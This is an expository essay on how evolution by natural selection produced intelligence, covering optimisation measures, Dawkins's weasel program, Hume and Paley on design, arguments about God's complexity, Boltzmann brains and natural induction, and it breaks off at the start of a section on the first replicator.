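# Intelligence as a product of evolution, and what follows when minds design minds

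## Intelligence, optimisation and blind search

Humans and other animals owe their intelligence to evolution by natural selection, the process Charles Darwin described in *On the Origin of Species* (1859), in which inherited differences that help organisms survive and reproduce become more common over generations. People build artificial intelligence, but their own brains evolved, so on Earth at least, evolved minds came before built ones. Two linked arguments concern this order.

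Whoever designs a mind must already have one, so the first mind had no designer and must have come from a process that works without thought. Natural selection is the obvious candidate. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on what natural selection can teach about advanced AI, argues that tracing even an alien intelligence back to its origin would almost certainly lead to natural selection, the only natural mechanism known to produce functional complexity.

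The other argument is that once evolved minds can build minds, and the built ones can help to build their successors, design may replace natural selection as the main source of new intelligence. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made a version of this argument in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*. He wrote that natural selection started by accident, and that minds able to redesign minds would break with everything since the first replicator (the first thing that caused copies of itself). If that is right, the history of life is a poor guide to how quickly new kinds of mind will appear.

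Both arguments depend on what counts as intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected experts' definitions of human intelligence and identified their common elements, which were an individual acting in an environment, a goal at which it can succeed or fail, and circumstances it cannot fully anticipate. They summarise these by saying that "intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Under this definition, memory, planning and reasoning matter only because they help an agent achieve its goals, so a crow, a person and a computer program can be compared.

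Legg and Hutter remark in the same paper that if survival or number of offspring were the measure of intelligence, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth, so being good at surviving is not the same as being intelligent. They also say that someone might eventually solve a hard problem without much intelligence by trying a vast number of solutions. Natural selection works in a rather similar way.

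### Measuring optimisation

An optimisation process is any process that reaches outcomes ranking high on some criterion far more often than random sampling would. Randomly rearranging a car's parts would almost never produce something that travels, let alone as well as the original car, yet car factories routinely produce arrangements that do.

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) puts a number on this. Rank all the possible outcomes from worst to best. Find the share of them that are at least as good as the one that actually occurred. Then

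bits of optimisation = log₂(1 / share).

Suppose you flip three coins and want as many heads as possible. There are eight equally likely results. Only one has three heads, so three heads scores log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Four of the eight are at least as good as two heads, so two heads scores 1 bit. Each extra bit halves the share of results that are at least as good. You would expect a 10-bit result once in 1,024 random samples, and a 40-bit result about once in a trillion.

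The number depends on the choice of baseline, and no baseline is neutral. *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) gives the example of a rocket that carries samples home from another planet. If you start by assuming that the samples could be anywhere in the space between the two planets, their safe arrival is enormously improbable. It is less improbable if you already take account of the fuel and the launch site, so the same landing counts for fewer bits.

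The figure also does not include the number of trials, as readers objected in the comments under *Measuring Optimization Power*. A search that finds a good design after a billion years scores the same as one that finds it in an afternoon. Yudkowsky responded by distinguishing optimization power from intelligence, which he defined as "efficient cross-domain optimization". This distinction matters for the question of origins because it allows for a process that achieves many bits of optimization but is stupid by any reasonable standard.

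### What makes natural selection blind

*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) starts from the standard conditions for natural selection, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970: individuals in a population differ, some kinds survive and reproduce at higher rates than others in a given environment, and offspring resemble their parents in the traits that cause those different rates. When all three conditions hold, the population will change. Biologists define fitness as the expected number of offspring, usually relative to rivals.

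Natural selection can spread a useful trait without anyone knowing what the trait is for. Suppose long-beaked finches have a fitness advantage *s* over short-beaked ones and make up a proportion *p* of the population. In the textbook model, that proportion rises each generation by *sp*(1 − *p*)/(1 + *sp*). With an advantage of 1 per cent, long-beaked finches go from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent in about 920 generations.

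The usual concept of natural selection requires reproduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* reserves the term for lineages of reproducing things. This excludes stars, which change over time and differ in how long they last, but have no offspring to inherit whatever made some of them last longer.

People often call this process blind, and the word covers two separate facts. The first is that variants arise randomly, through mutation and the reshuffling of genes in sex. Selection gives the change its direction, as *The Basics of Evolution Strategies* (2024) explains. "Random" here means that mutations are not aimed at what would be useful, not that every mutation is equally likely. For example, a cold climate does not make mutations for thicker fur more likely because fur would help.

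The other fact is that a gene's spread depends only on whether its present bearers do better, on average, than those without it. Birch (2016) makes this point explicitly in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*. A half-formed organ that harms its bearers now and brings them no benefit tends to disappear, however useful the finished version would have been ten thousand generations later.

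A blind search generates variants without predicting which will succeed, but its results are not necessarily random.

### A phrase of 28 characters

Richard Dawkins made this point with a toy example in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). The task is to produce the line METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, from *Hamlet*, on a keyboard with 26 letters and a space bar. The line has 28 characters, so there are 27²⁸ possible strings, and a random draw succeeds about once in 1.2 × 10⁴⁰ tries. On the scale above, hitting it counts as about 133 bits.

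Extra searchers barely help in a random search. Arthur calculates that a billion random tries with a 26-letter alphabet can be expected to find a target of about 6 letters, while a billion searchers making a billion tries each can be expected to find one of about 12.

Dawkins's alternative was cumulative selection, in which each round starts from the survivors of the last, so small gains add up. His program began with a random string and made many copies of it, with occasional errors. It kept whichever copy most resembled the target phrase and bred the next batch from it. In the run Dawkins printed, the whole phrase appeared at generation 43.

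The exact number depends on the settings, but Arthur solves a simplified version that shows why it is always small. It works like a combination lock with 28 wheels. In each round, all the wheels showing the wrong character spin at once, and the correct ones stay put. Each spinning wheel has a 1 in 27 chance of landing on the right character, so the expected time is roughly 27 × (ln 28 + 0.58), or about 106 rounds. In the slowest version, the characters have to be found in order from left to right, which takes an expected 729 rounds. Lengthening the phrase by one character adds 26 rounds to this slow version, but multiplies the length of a random search by 27.

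The lock version involves no population or reproduction, and Arthur uses it to argue that cumulative selection is a broader category than natural selection. Cumulative selection does, however, need memory. If wheels that are already right slip too often, the search loses gains as fast as it makes them and becomes effectively random. In living things, heredity provides this memory.

The example leaves out a good deal, as Dawkins himself said. Its most obvious fault is that the program compares every string with a finished phrase that the programmer typed in beforehand. Nature has no such target, only organisms that do or do not leave offspring under present conditions. Arthur replies that nobody offers the model as a picture of evolution heading for a goal. It is meant to show, in hindsight, how long random variation would have needed to reach something complicated that already exists from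 a simple beginning.

That seems a fair defence, but it does not address a second, arguably more serious omission. The program scores each letter separately, so every wrong string has a slightly better neighbour, whereas real traits interact. Arthur illustrates the difficulty with a game in which HEAD must be turned into TAIL one letter at a time. If any string is allowed along the way, four changes are enough. If every step must be a real word, just as every ancestor must be a viable organism, one route is HEAD, HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL, TAIL, and the move from TEAL to TELL brings the word no closer to TAIL. For some pairs of words no route exists. Dawkins's example establishes that accumulation makes an enormous difference where a path of workable steps is available, but no program of this kind can show whether such a path led to brains, which is a question about biology.

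### Does evolution optimise anything?

According to *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026), evolution optimises nothing, at least in the engineer's sense. The human brain came about with no objective function (a formula that scores each outcome), no designer and no training pipeline.

*Direct From Darwin* (2026), a preprint from the same month, leans the other way. It derives a set of update rules from evolutionary principles and finds that several standard optimisation methods already follow them. One is stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce its measured error. The correspondence is striking, but it does not show that natural populations evolve the way neural networks are trained.

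Biologists disagree about a more precise version of this question, whether natural selection reliably raises fitness. Many ecologists assume it does, but most population geneticists doubt it. Birch separates the claim that populations move towards higher average fitness from the claim that they come to rest where it is highest. Both are true in simple models with one gene, random mating and fitness that does not depend on how common each type is, but both can fail when those assumptions are relaxed. In a two-gene model that the statistician Patrick Moran published in 1964, average fitness goes down over time. This happens because sex shuffles genes, and a gene that helped a parent may do harm when combined with different genes in the offspring.

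Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, accepts that average fitness can fall and still defends the language of optimisation. If each individual in a population does better by being selfish, selfish types leave more offspring, and the direct effect is to raise average fitness. But everyone then has more selfish neighbours, and the harm from this outweighs the gain. A theorem by the geneticist Ronald Fisher isolates the direct effect. It states that the increase in average fitness due to natural selection itself equals the genetic variance in fitness. A variance is never negative, so for Gardner selection always pushes towards higher fitness, even when average fitness is falling overall.

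Birch considers the same theorem and does not think a partial effect of this sort amounts to a biologically meaningful principle of maximisation. In his chapter *Wright's Adaptive Landscape, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem*, the philosopher Samir Okasha also finds only a weak sense in which selection optimises, and warns against likening it to goal-directed choice. The disagreement here is mostly about which part of the change should be called optimisation, not about what populations do.

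The arguments about minds need a much weaker claim than Fisher's theorem. On the definition above, evolution is an optimisation process if it produces working eyes and brains far more often than randomly shuffling molecules would. It plainly does, whether or not average fitness rises. We are the ones who rank eyes by how well they see. Yudkowsky concedes in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* that the label is an approximation, since neither evolution nor human beings have consistent preferences. Evolution is harder to fit under the stricter definition in *The ground of optimization*, where the researcher Alex Flint reserves the term "optimizing system" for one that tends from a broad range of starting points towards a small set of target states, despite disturbances. A ball rolling to the bottom of a crater easily qualifies, but it is much less clear which small set of states life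 on Earth is tending towards. The critics are right that none of these definitions justifies the idea that evolution was heading for intelligence.

### From random sampling to design

Searches differ in how much they carry over from one try to the next. Random sampling carries over nothing. Cumulative selection starts each round from what survived the last, but every variant still has to be built and tested by whether it survives. Breeding adds a person who chooses the criterion. Dawkins's program belongs with breeding, because the programmer fixed what counted as success, while the copying errors remained random.

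Design is search guided by a representation of the goal and by a prediction of how a variant will behave before anyone builds it. An engineer can calculate that a bridge would collapse without building it. Yudkowsky writes in *Thou Art Godshatter* that natural selection works only through actual consequences, whereas brains can imagine them. His imaginary debate *Surprised by Brains* attributes this ability to abstraction, which lets brains use a few tested cases to predict untried ones. Abstraction helps only where the problem has regularities. If neighbouring designs had nothing in common, an engineer would do no better than random search.

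These are points on a spectrum, and real engineering is spread along it. Aircraft makers calculate, but they also build prototypes and employ test pilots because their forecasts can be wrong. For the same reason, a mind can be designed even if its makers don't understand how it works inside. A designed mind here means an intelligent system that exists only because earlier minds deliberately worked to produce it.

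## The argument that the first mind had no designer

A designed mind needs an earlier mind to design it, which raises the question of where the first designers came from. The usual answer is that the first mind had no designer.

1. Minds are complex and organised.
2. Organisation of this kind needs an explanation.
3. Design explains it only by appeal to an earlier mind.
4. The chain of designers cannot go back for ever.
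5. So some mind arose from something that was not a mind.

No single philosopher made the argument in this form. The claims about organisation come from the design argument for God, whose best-known defender was the English clergyman William Paley. The chain of designers comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who used it against the design argument. Hume could not explain how a mindless process might do a designer's work, but Charles Darwin did in 1859.

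Part of this argument can be proved from two assumptions: a designer always exists before the mind it designs, and only finitely many minds have ever existed. From any mind, we can trace back to its designer, then to that designer's designer, and so on. (If a team did the work, we can follow any member.) This chain can never return to an earlier mind, because that mind would have to be older than itself. Since there are only finitely many minds, the chain must end at one that nobody designed.

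Wherever you draw the line for being able to design a mind, the earliest creatures past it had no predecessors that could have designed them. The argument holds even though minds come in degrees and nobody could identify the first one, just as nobody could identify the first mammal.

The proof shows only that there is an undesigned mind, while the fifth step is that some mind arose from something mindless. A God who has always existed would also be an undesigned mind. The fifth step therefore requires ruling out a mind that never arose, and most of the philosophical dispute is about whether anyone can do that.

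### Locke's pebble and Paley's watch

Most European thinkers before Darwin would have found the fifth step plainly false, and John Locke thought he could prove that it was. In Book IV, chapter 10 of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), Locke starts from the fact that he exists and argues that, since nothing can come from nothing, something must have existed from eternity. Duncan points out in *Locke, God, and Materialism* that these premises show at most that something existed at every past time, but Locke concludes that a single being has existed throughout.

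Locke then asks whether this eternal being could be matter without thought. He imagines a pebble that has always existed, with its parts at rest and nothing else in the world. He thinks it would stay that way because it cannot set itself moving. Adding motion could change the shape and size of things and make particles knock against one another, but Locke held that this would never produce a thought. He concludes that the eternal being must think.

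Dennett (1995), in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, more or less reads Locke's argument as a report on what people in the seventeenth century could imagine. That reading fits poorly with Locke's own warning, earlier in Book IV, against deciding what the human mind is made of by asking what we can conceive. On Duncan's more charitable reading, the argument rests on a principle about causes that Locke shared with the philosopher Ralph Cudworth. A cause must already have every perfection (roughly, every valuable power or quality) that it gives to its effects, in at least the same degree. Thought is a greater perfection than motion, so if moving matter produced thought, the extra perfection would have come from nowhere.

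If this principle were true, the fifth step would fail, because nothing better could come from something worse. But there is little reason to believe it. Duncan wonders in a footnote whether it would commit Locke to saying that children can never be more perfect than their parents. Natural selection, if it works as biologists think, violates the principle on a far larger scale. Locke denied that unthinking matter could have been the original source of thought. He did not reject thinking matter as such, since he allowed that God might have added the power of thought to the matter of our bodies.

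Paley reached a similar conclusion by looking at how parts fit together. In *Natural Theology* (1802), he imagines crossing a heath and finding a stone, which for all he knows has always lain there. He could not say the same of a watch, because its parts fit together so as to tell the time, and a slightly different arrangement would not work. He infers that somebody must have made it. Dennett notes that Cicero had used sundials and water clocks in the same way in ancient Rome. Paley then found the same fit of parts to purposes in eyes and other organs, and concluded that they had a maker too.

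Paley also anticipated the objection that living things, unlike watches, come from other living things. He imagined a watch that could make further watches, and asked whether the finder would still need to suppose a watchmaker. He thought so, because tracing the watch back through earlier watches never explains the arrangement of its parts, even if the series is infinite. The argument is good, but Paley applied it only to watches, when a watchmaker is also an organised thing whose arrangement needs explaining.

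### Philo's reply

Hume had already made this point in his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, published posthumously in 1779. The character Cleanthes defends the design argument, and Philo, a sceptic, attacks it. In Part IV, Philo asks what we gain by explaining an orderly world through an orderly mind. He argues that if God planned the world as an architect plans a house, then the divine mind contained many distinct ideas in a particular arrangement, and that this arrangement of ideas needs a cause as much as the world of objects does.

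Philo has some evidence for this, since the only minds we have experience of are delicate. He says that a person's thinking can be altered by age, the state of the body, weather, food, company and books. As far as anyone can tell, thought depends on at least as many causes as a plant or an animal does. So anyone who traces the material world to a mind has the same reason to trace that mind to another, and so on without end. If we may stop somewhere, Philo asks, why not stop at the material world? He compares this regress to the old story of the Indian philosopher who said the world rested on an elephant, and then had to say what the elephant stood on.

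Cleanthes reasonably answers that in ordinary life we accept an explanation without asking what explains it. He says, "I have found a Deity; and here I stop my enquiry." The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga gave a modern version of this answer in a 2007 review of Richard Dawkins's *The God Delusion*. If explorers on a distant planet found what looked like tractors, they would be right to infer that somebody had built them. It would be silly to object that the builders must be at least as complex as the tractors and so explain nothing.

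Plantinga is right about the tractors, but the explorers wanted to know how those tractors got there, not how the universe came to contain organised things at all. Philo relies on a similar distinction in his reply to Cleanthes. Scientists make progress when they explain particular effects by more general causes, even if those causes remain mysterious, but explaining one particular thing by another that is equally hard to account for is not progress. Design can therefore be a good explanation of a particular mind, but another mind cannot explain why there are minds at all.

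Philo also came close to an alternative. He suggests that the world's maker might have been a stupid mechanic who copied the work of others, after a long history of botched worlds and slow improvement. He also supposes that a finite amount of matter, shuffled forever by a blind force, would eventually fall into an arrangement that kept itself going. Any world we observed would then be one of the stable ones. Dennett quotes both passages as near misses. The shuffled matter lacks what makes cumulative selection fast, because when an arrangement breaks down, nothing from it carries over to the next attempt.

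Hume did not pursue either idea. At the end of the book, Philo grants that the cause of order in the universe probably bears some remote resemblance to human intelligence, a concession that has puzzled readers ever since. Dennett thinks Hume made it because he could not think of anything else that would explain that order. The philosopher Dallas Willard, in an unpublished response to Dawkins, *Reflections on Dawkins' The Blind Watchmaker*, thinks Hume meant it, and that this cautious conclusion is about as much as the design argument can support.

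### Darwin's inversion

According to Dennett, Darwin accepted Paley's premise that a watch or an eye embodies a great deal of work, which Dennett likens to a company's research and development. Darwin discovered that this work could be done without a mind, over an enormous number of small steps, as long as something preserved the results of each step, as heredity does in living things.

An early critic saw this implication. He complained that Darwin had put "Absolute Ignorance" in the place of "Absolute Wisdom", and that the whole theory amounted to the claim that a flawless machine can come about without anyone knowing how to build one. Dennett attributes the passage to a writer called MacKenzie and dates it to 1868. MacKenzie was almost certainly Robert Mackenzie Beverley, whose *The Darwinian Theory of the Transmutation of Species* came out with the same London publisher in 1867. The Darwin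 Correspondence Project describes Beverley as a poet and controversialist who wrote anonymously against Darwinian theory.

Beverley meant this as a reduction to absurdity, and called Darwin's idea a strange inversion of reasoning. Dennett happily adopted the phrase. His later paper *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"* (2009) adds a second inversion from the mathematician Alan Turing, that a machine can do arithmetic perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is. Together, the two inversions address most of what Locke found inconceivable. Darwin showed how something that understands nothing could build a thing that works, and Turing showed how that thing could be made of parts that don't understand anything either. It is much less clear whether this accounts for consciousness, but the argument about origins doesn't need an answer to that question as long as intelligence means the ability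 to achieve goals.

Dennett uses two images to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate explanations of design. A skyhook lifts things while hanging from nothing, and he uses the term for any mind-like force that does design work but did not itself come from mindless processes. A crane also lifts things, but it stands on the ground and has to be built from parts already there. Small cranes can help build larger ones. Sexual reproduction is a crane because it speeds up evolution and is itself a product of evolution. Genetic engineering is also a crane, provided that the engineers evolved. If their minds were instead created by some special act, the same work would depend on a skyhook.

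On this view, minds had to evolve before they could design anything. Dennett asks which find would be more exciting on an apparently deserted alien beach, a clam or a rake for digging clams. The rake is far simpler, but it would be the more exciting find because a planet can't produce a rake until it has produced a rake maker, which is a much greater piece of design than any clam.

Dennett also claims that any successful account of where design comes from must have the same logical form as Darwin's, because every rival ends in a circle or an infinite regress. This seems too strong. To avoid the regress, an explanation has to begin with something other than a mind, but chance assembly and self-organisation would do that too. If they fail, they must fail for some other reason.

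If an intelligent agent designed nature, Yudkowsky asks in *The Wonder of Evolution* (2007), who designed the agent, and where is the first design without a designer? He argues that evolution can answer this only because it is so unimpressive. It works despite being slow, wasteful and stupid. People who ask this question often look for something impressive to put at the start, but a brilliant first cause would itself need explaining.

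Yudkowsky describes how small steps could build machinery whose parts all depend on one another, as the parts of a mind seem to. People often doubt that this is possible. First, a simple gene A spreads because it is slightly useful by itself. Once nearly everyone has A, a gene B that is useful only alongside A can spread too. Then a modified version of A appears that relies on B. From that point neither works without the other, and someone who saw only the finished pair might conclude that they had to arrive together. Yudkowsky's real example is DNA and the ribosome, the cell's protein factory, each of which is useless without the other. RNA can both store information and drive chemical reactions, though it does both rather badly. He thinks RNA almost certainly came first, and this is the leading hypothesis, though not quite as settled as he suggests.

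Evolution does not explain the first replicator, and Yudkowsky is firm that nobody should expect it to. The first thing that copied itself had no parent and so no history of selection. He regards its origin as an accident that only had to happen once, and it must have copied itself very poorly. The accident needed luck and chemistry but no designer, since a crude self-copying molecule is nothing like a mind.

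Willard objects that evolution can work only on things that already reproduce, in an environment that already follows laws. Some order must therefore have existed before evolution began, so not all order evolved. He is right, and this counts against anyone who thinks that Darwin explained the universe, but it does little to weaken the argument about minds. Dennett distinguishes order, which is mere regularity, from design, which is regularity put to some use. The solar system is extremely regular, but it serves no purpose. Paley's reasoning and the second step of the argument apply to arrangements that do serve a purpose. The laws of physics may also need an explanation, but that explanation doesn't have to be a mind.

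Natural selection could itself have been designed. In an 1860 letter to the botanist Asa Gray, Darwin was inclined to think that everything resulted from designed laws, with the details left to chance. Dennett says that the inventor of the automatic transmission was no fool, and a God who set up natural selection and then left it alone might likewise seem cleverer than one who made each species individually. This view changes nothing in biology, but it puts a mind before the first evolved mind, and we can then ask what caused that mind, as Philo does in Hume's *Dialogues*.

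### God as the Ultimate Boeing 747

The astronomer Fred Hoyle compared the chance of life starting on Earth to the chance that a hurricane in a scrapyard would assemble a Boeing 747. In *The God Delusion* (2006), Dawkins turns this comparison against the idea of a designer. He argues that anything capable of designing an improbable thing must be at least as improbable itself, so God is "the Ultimate Boeing 747". He had made much the same argument twenty years earlier in a passage of *The Blind Watchmaker* that Willard quotes. Explaining the machinery of DNA by a designer, he argued there, leaves the designer's origin unexplained, and anyone who answers that God was always there might as well say the same of DNA.

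Willard finds this unfair for two reasons. First, every explanation stops somewhere, and Dawkins's own account stops at an orderly physical world whose origin he does not explain either. Second, we know that DNA depends on other things and came into existence, whereas believers hold that God depends on nothing else and had no beginning. Willard admits that this does not show that God exists, but it does show that the comparison with DNA assumes what Dawkins needed to prove.

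Other theists deny that God is complex. The British philosopher Richard Swinburne argues in *The Existence of God* that theism is a very simple hypothesis, because it postulates one being with unlimited power, knowledge and freedom. He thinks a limit needs explaining but the absence of one doesn't, and that scientists likewise prefer a value of zero or infinity to an arbitrary one in between if both fit the data. Dawkins replied that a being able to keep track of every particle in the universe and everyone's thoughts and prayers could hardly be simple. Swinburne seems to be talking about the hypothesis, and Dawkins about the being it describes. A hypothesis can be short to state even if it describes something extremely intricate, and the first step of the argument is about the being.

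An older tradition, which includes Thomas Aquinas, does make the stronger claim that God has no parts of any kind. Plantinga appeals to it against Dawkins, who defines complex things as having parts arranged in a way unlikely to have come about by chance. Something without parts can't be complex in that sense. The best-known reply comes from Hume's theist, Cleanthes, who says that a mind which is wholly simple and unchanging, with no succession of distinct thoughts, has no reason, no will and no love, and "is no mind at all." Cleanthes is not obviously right. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, intelligence depends only on what an agent can achieve, so an all-powerful being would be intelligent whatever did or didn't go on inside it. But nobody has described how something without parts could compare two plans or tell one prayer from another. Every mind anyone has been able to study has parts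 that matter. Damage to one region of a human brain, for example, can take away speech while leaving much of the rest intact.

Plantinga's other reply is that if classical theism is true, God exists necessarily, so God's existence has a probability of 1. This is valid, and it exposes a weakness in the 747 argument, because by "improbable" Dawkins means unlikely to come together by chance, and nobody thinks that God came together. But whether a necessary mind is even possible is disputed, so a sceptic has no reason to grant that one exists. And if something has to exist necessarily, it might be the physical world, as Cleanthes himself suggests in Part IX of the *Dialogues*.

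So Dawkins does not prove that there is no God, and the fifth step is also unproven for anyone who takes the idea of a necessary or eternal mind seriously. But theists have to accept that this mind would be very unlike every other mind we know of, and that nobody designed it. Swinburne and Plantinga would presumably readily accept both.

### An endless past, or mind in everything

One way to deny that any mind was undesigned is to suppose that every designer had a designer, so that the series has no first member, just as there is no smallest negative whole number. Willard believes this is impossible because the series of causes leading up to the present is complete, and nothing infinite can be complete. But the negative whole numbers, counted upwards, end at minus one and have no beginning, and it is hard to find a contradiction in a past with the same structure.

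The best argument on the other side is again Hume's. In Part IX, Cleanthes says that someone who has explained each of twenty particles separately has nothing left to explain about the twenty. By the same reasoning, if an earlier mind accounts for each mind in an endless series, there is nothing more to explain. An example Leibniz gave in 1697 makes this look doubtful. Suppose a geometry book was copied from an earlier copy, which was copied from a still earlier one, and so on for ever. You can explain each copy by the one before it, but not why the book is about geometry. Similarly, an endless chain of designers would pass organisation along without accounting for it.

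That makes the endless chain unsatisfying, but not impossible, so the fourth step needs support from physics. The observable universe has been expanding from a hot, dense state for about 13.8 billion years, and for the first few hundred thousand years it was too hot for stable atoms, and therefore for brains. If designing a mind takes at least a year, fewer than 13.8 billion generations of designers could fit into that time. An infinite series would fit only if design became faster without limit the further back the series went. This evidence is about as good as evidence on such questions gets, but it does not rule out minds not made of matter, or designers that may have existed before the hot early state.

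Some philosophers would object to the question itself because they think mind never had to arise. Panpsychists hold that even the simplest bits of matter have some kind of experience. Locke considered and dismissed a similar view. Duncan explains that Locke thought thinking particles would amount to an infinity of gods, and that so many separate thinkers of limited power could never have produced the order we see in nature. Modern panpsychists don't claim that electrons make plans, so the objection about gods doesn't apply to them. The point about order still has some force, because even if every particle in your head has some experience, we still have to explain how those particles form a creature that can make a watch. If panpsychism is true, organised minds arose from matter that could feel in some minimal way but couldn't think, and someone who cares about the origin of intelligence can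 accept that.

Idealists go further and hold that matter itself depends on mind. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, came to believe something of the sort. He wrote that the forces that control matter must be products of mind, and later exempted human consciousness from evolution altogether. Darwin told him he hoped that Wallace had not "murdered too completely your own and my child". If one great mind lies behind everything, the questions about God's simplicity and necessity apply to it without much change, but however they are answered, it too would be undesigned.

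### A seeded planet and a simulated world

We can test the argument by supposing that human beings did have designers. In 1973 the scientists Francis Crick and Leslie Orgel suggested that a distant civilisation might have sent microbes to the young Earth in a spacecraft. Such a civilisation would have had time to arise, because the universe was already about nine billion years old when the Earth formed.

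If they were right, life on Earth began with a deliberate act, but our minds would still have evolved here over roughly four billion years. The senders would have designed human beings only in the thin sense that someone who scatters seed designs a forest. They lived in the same universe as we do, with the same limited past, so the physical evidence applies to them too. Whether they evolved, had a designer, or arose in some other way, after finitely many steps we still reach a mind without a designer, but on another planet.

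If our universe is instead a program running on someone's computer, the programmers might have written our minds directly and invented the fossils, or they might have specified some physical laws and waited for minds to evolve. In either case the designers are real, and Philo's question is the right one to ask. If they also live in a simulation, the question applies to whoever runs it.

This case is harder than the alien one, because it takes away the evidence that the chain is finite. Our universe is 13.8 billion years old, but programmers can give a simulated universe any age they like. We would not know how long their own universe had lasted, or whether it had a beginning. Limits on computing power restrict how many simulations can run beneath a given world, since a simulation can't use more than its host has available, but they don't cap the number of levels above it. The hosts would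 only have to be larger at each level up, and from inside we could not tell whether the series ends.

Suppose the regress of designers does stop, at a topmost world containing a mind nobody designed. We would still not know that natural selection had made that mind. The physics of that world might allow minds to arise in ways that ours does not, or might allow some minds to have always existed. Dawkins wrote in 1986 that a good case could be made for Darwinism wherever in the universe life may exist. He may well be right, but the regress of designers does not support his claim. He needs evidence about which mindless processes can produce a mind.

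## Whether natural selection is the only unaided route to a mind

If no designer made the first mind, some mindless process did, and biologists have long thought there is only one candidate. August Weismann, a leading evolutionist of the generation after Darwin, wrote in 1893 that we must accept natural selection as the explanation of adaptation "because it is the only possible explanation we can conceive" (quoted by the Nature Institute). In his 1983 paper "Universal Darwinism", Dawkins claimed that only Darwinian selection can, even in principle, explain adaptive complexity. The philosopher Tim Lewens gave a talk on that claim, and his *Universal Darwinism* (2021) still treats it as open to debate.

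The claim that selection is the "only" unaided route to a mind could mean that it is the only route anyone knows of, the only one with a real chance of working in a universe like ours, or the only one possible. *Universal Selection Theory*, a chapter of the book *Without Miracles*, takes Dawkins to mean that selection is the only explanation currently available, which is a much more modest claim than Weismann's. None of these readings concerns a mind that has always existed, since it would have needed no route.

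### Brains by accident

Chance could also produce a mind, so natural selection is not the only possible unaided route. In the 1870s the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann explained why entropy, a measure of disorder, almost always rises: disordered arrangements of particles vastly outnumber ordered ones. But entropy can occasionally fall, and if particles shuffle for long enough, they will by accident form any arrangement that physics allows, including a working human brain with false memories of a childhood. Physicists call this a Boltzmann brain.

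The chance of a fluctuation that lowers entropy by ΔS is roughly e^(−ΔS/k), where k is Boltzmann's constant. A brain has about 10²⁶ atoms. Even if putting each atom in place lowered entropy by only one k, the chance would be one in a number with about 43 million billion billion digits. If each of the 10⁸⁰ or so atoms in the observable universe had tried a new arrangement at every Planck time (the shortest interval with a clear meaning in known physics) since the Big Bang, there would still have been only about 10¹⁴¹ tries.

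Most brains that formed by chance would last only an instant in empty space. They would achieve no goals, so they would hardly count as intelligent on Legg and Hutter's definition. To achieve goals, they would need a body and surroundings that also formed by chance, which is even less likely.

How likely a brain is to form by chance depends on how long the universe lasts. If it lasts forever and random fluctuations never stop, even events this rare happen infinitely often, and accidental brains may outnumber evolved ones. Many cosmologists take this as a sign that something is wrong with any theory that predicts it. The physicist Sean Carroll argues that such a theory is self-defeating, because if you were probably a fluctuation, your memories of the evidence for the theory would probably be accidents too. For the 13.8 billion years so far, though, we can ignore brains that form by chance.

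### Order without selection

Matter often becomes orderly without selection or great luck. Snowflakes have six arms because of the way water molecules pack together. The biologist Stuart Kauffman calls this "order for free", and his best-known example is a network of genes with random connections. Each gene is either on or off, and a random rule determines its next state from the states of two other genes. A network of 100,000 genes has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states, yet Kauffman's simulations suggested that it would usually settle into a repeating cycle of a few hundred. Later researchers found that large networks are less orderly than his samples implied.

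A repeating cycle is order rather than design in Dennett's sense, because it has no function in itself. Kauffman himself thinks that selection works on the order that self-organisation supplies.

*Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014) comes closer to explaining function. It argues, without reference to replication or selection, that matter under a changing outside force should tend towards arrangements that are unusually reliable at absorbing and dissipating energy from that force. But absorbing energy well is far from pursuing goals in many environments.

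*Natural Induction* (Buckley, Lewens and colleagues, 2024) presents the most direct challenge to the claim that natural selection is the only unaided route to a mind. The paper first excludes brains and artificial neural networks, which adapt without selection, because evolution produced the brains and engineers built the networks. A real rival must work without selection, and the origin of its machinery must be explainable without selection or design.

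One candidate for a system that adapts without natural selection is a network of masses joined by springs. Left alone, it settles into a nearby arrangement where the springs are less strained, though rarely the best one available. Real springs give way slightly under tension, so if the network is repeatedly shaken and left to settle, each arrangement it rests in becomes a little easier to reach again. Good arrangements tend to have features in common (the same two masses may be close together in most of them), and the network gradually becomes more likely to settle into arrangements with those features. Eventually it settles into better arrangements than any it had found before.

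The team ran ten simulations of this. In eight, the strain energy of the final arrangement was more than three standard deviations below the average reached by the original network. They also encoded a standard computer science problem, splitting a network into two groups so as to cut as many links as possible. In eight of ten runs, the solution was more than four standard deviations better than the average without learning.

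Buckley and colleagues count something as adaptation if it solves problems better than simple hill-climbing and improves with experience. By this definition, which seems reasonable, selection is not the only possible source of adaptation. They don't claim that the right conditions are common in nature, and their examples are all simulations of problems that suit the method. More importantly for minds, the network adjusts its existing springs but adds no new parts, and it stops improving once it has settled on one good arrangement. Watson, Levin and Lewens (2025), in *Evolution by natural induction*, extend the idea to biology, but nobody has shown that natural induction could assemble anything like a nervous system from scratch.

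Part of the dispute is about how to define natural selection. In Footnotes2Plato's *Evolution by Natural Induction Dialogue with Timothy Jackson* (2025), the philosopher Matt Segall wonders whether the team has defined it too narrowly. Arthur requires only random variation, states that differ in how long they persist, and some memory of recent states, and the springs arguably meet all three conditions. In *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* (2026), Papale, Kulish and colleagues go further and apply the term "natural selection" itself to a computer model in which nothing reproduces. Lewens seems to have changed his mind about the substance. He co-wrote the counterexample three years after a 2021 talk in which, according to the Cambridge Philosophical Society's summary, he argued that adaptation always required variation and selection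 at some point in a system's history.

### An accident that copied itself

Because selection can't explain the first replicator, everyone who thinks that minds evolved needs an accident or a chemical path before evolution starts.

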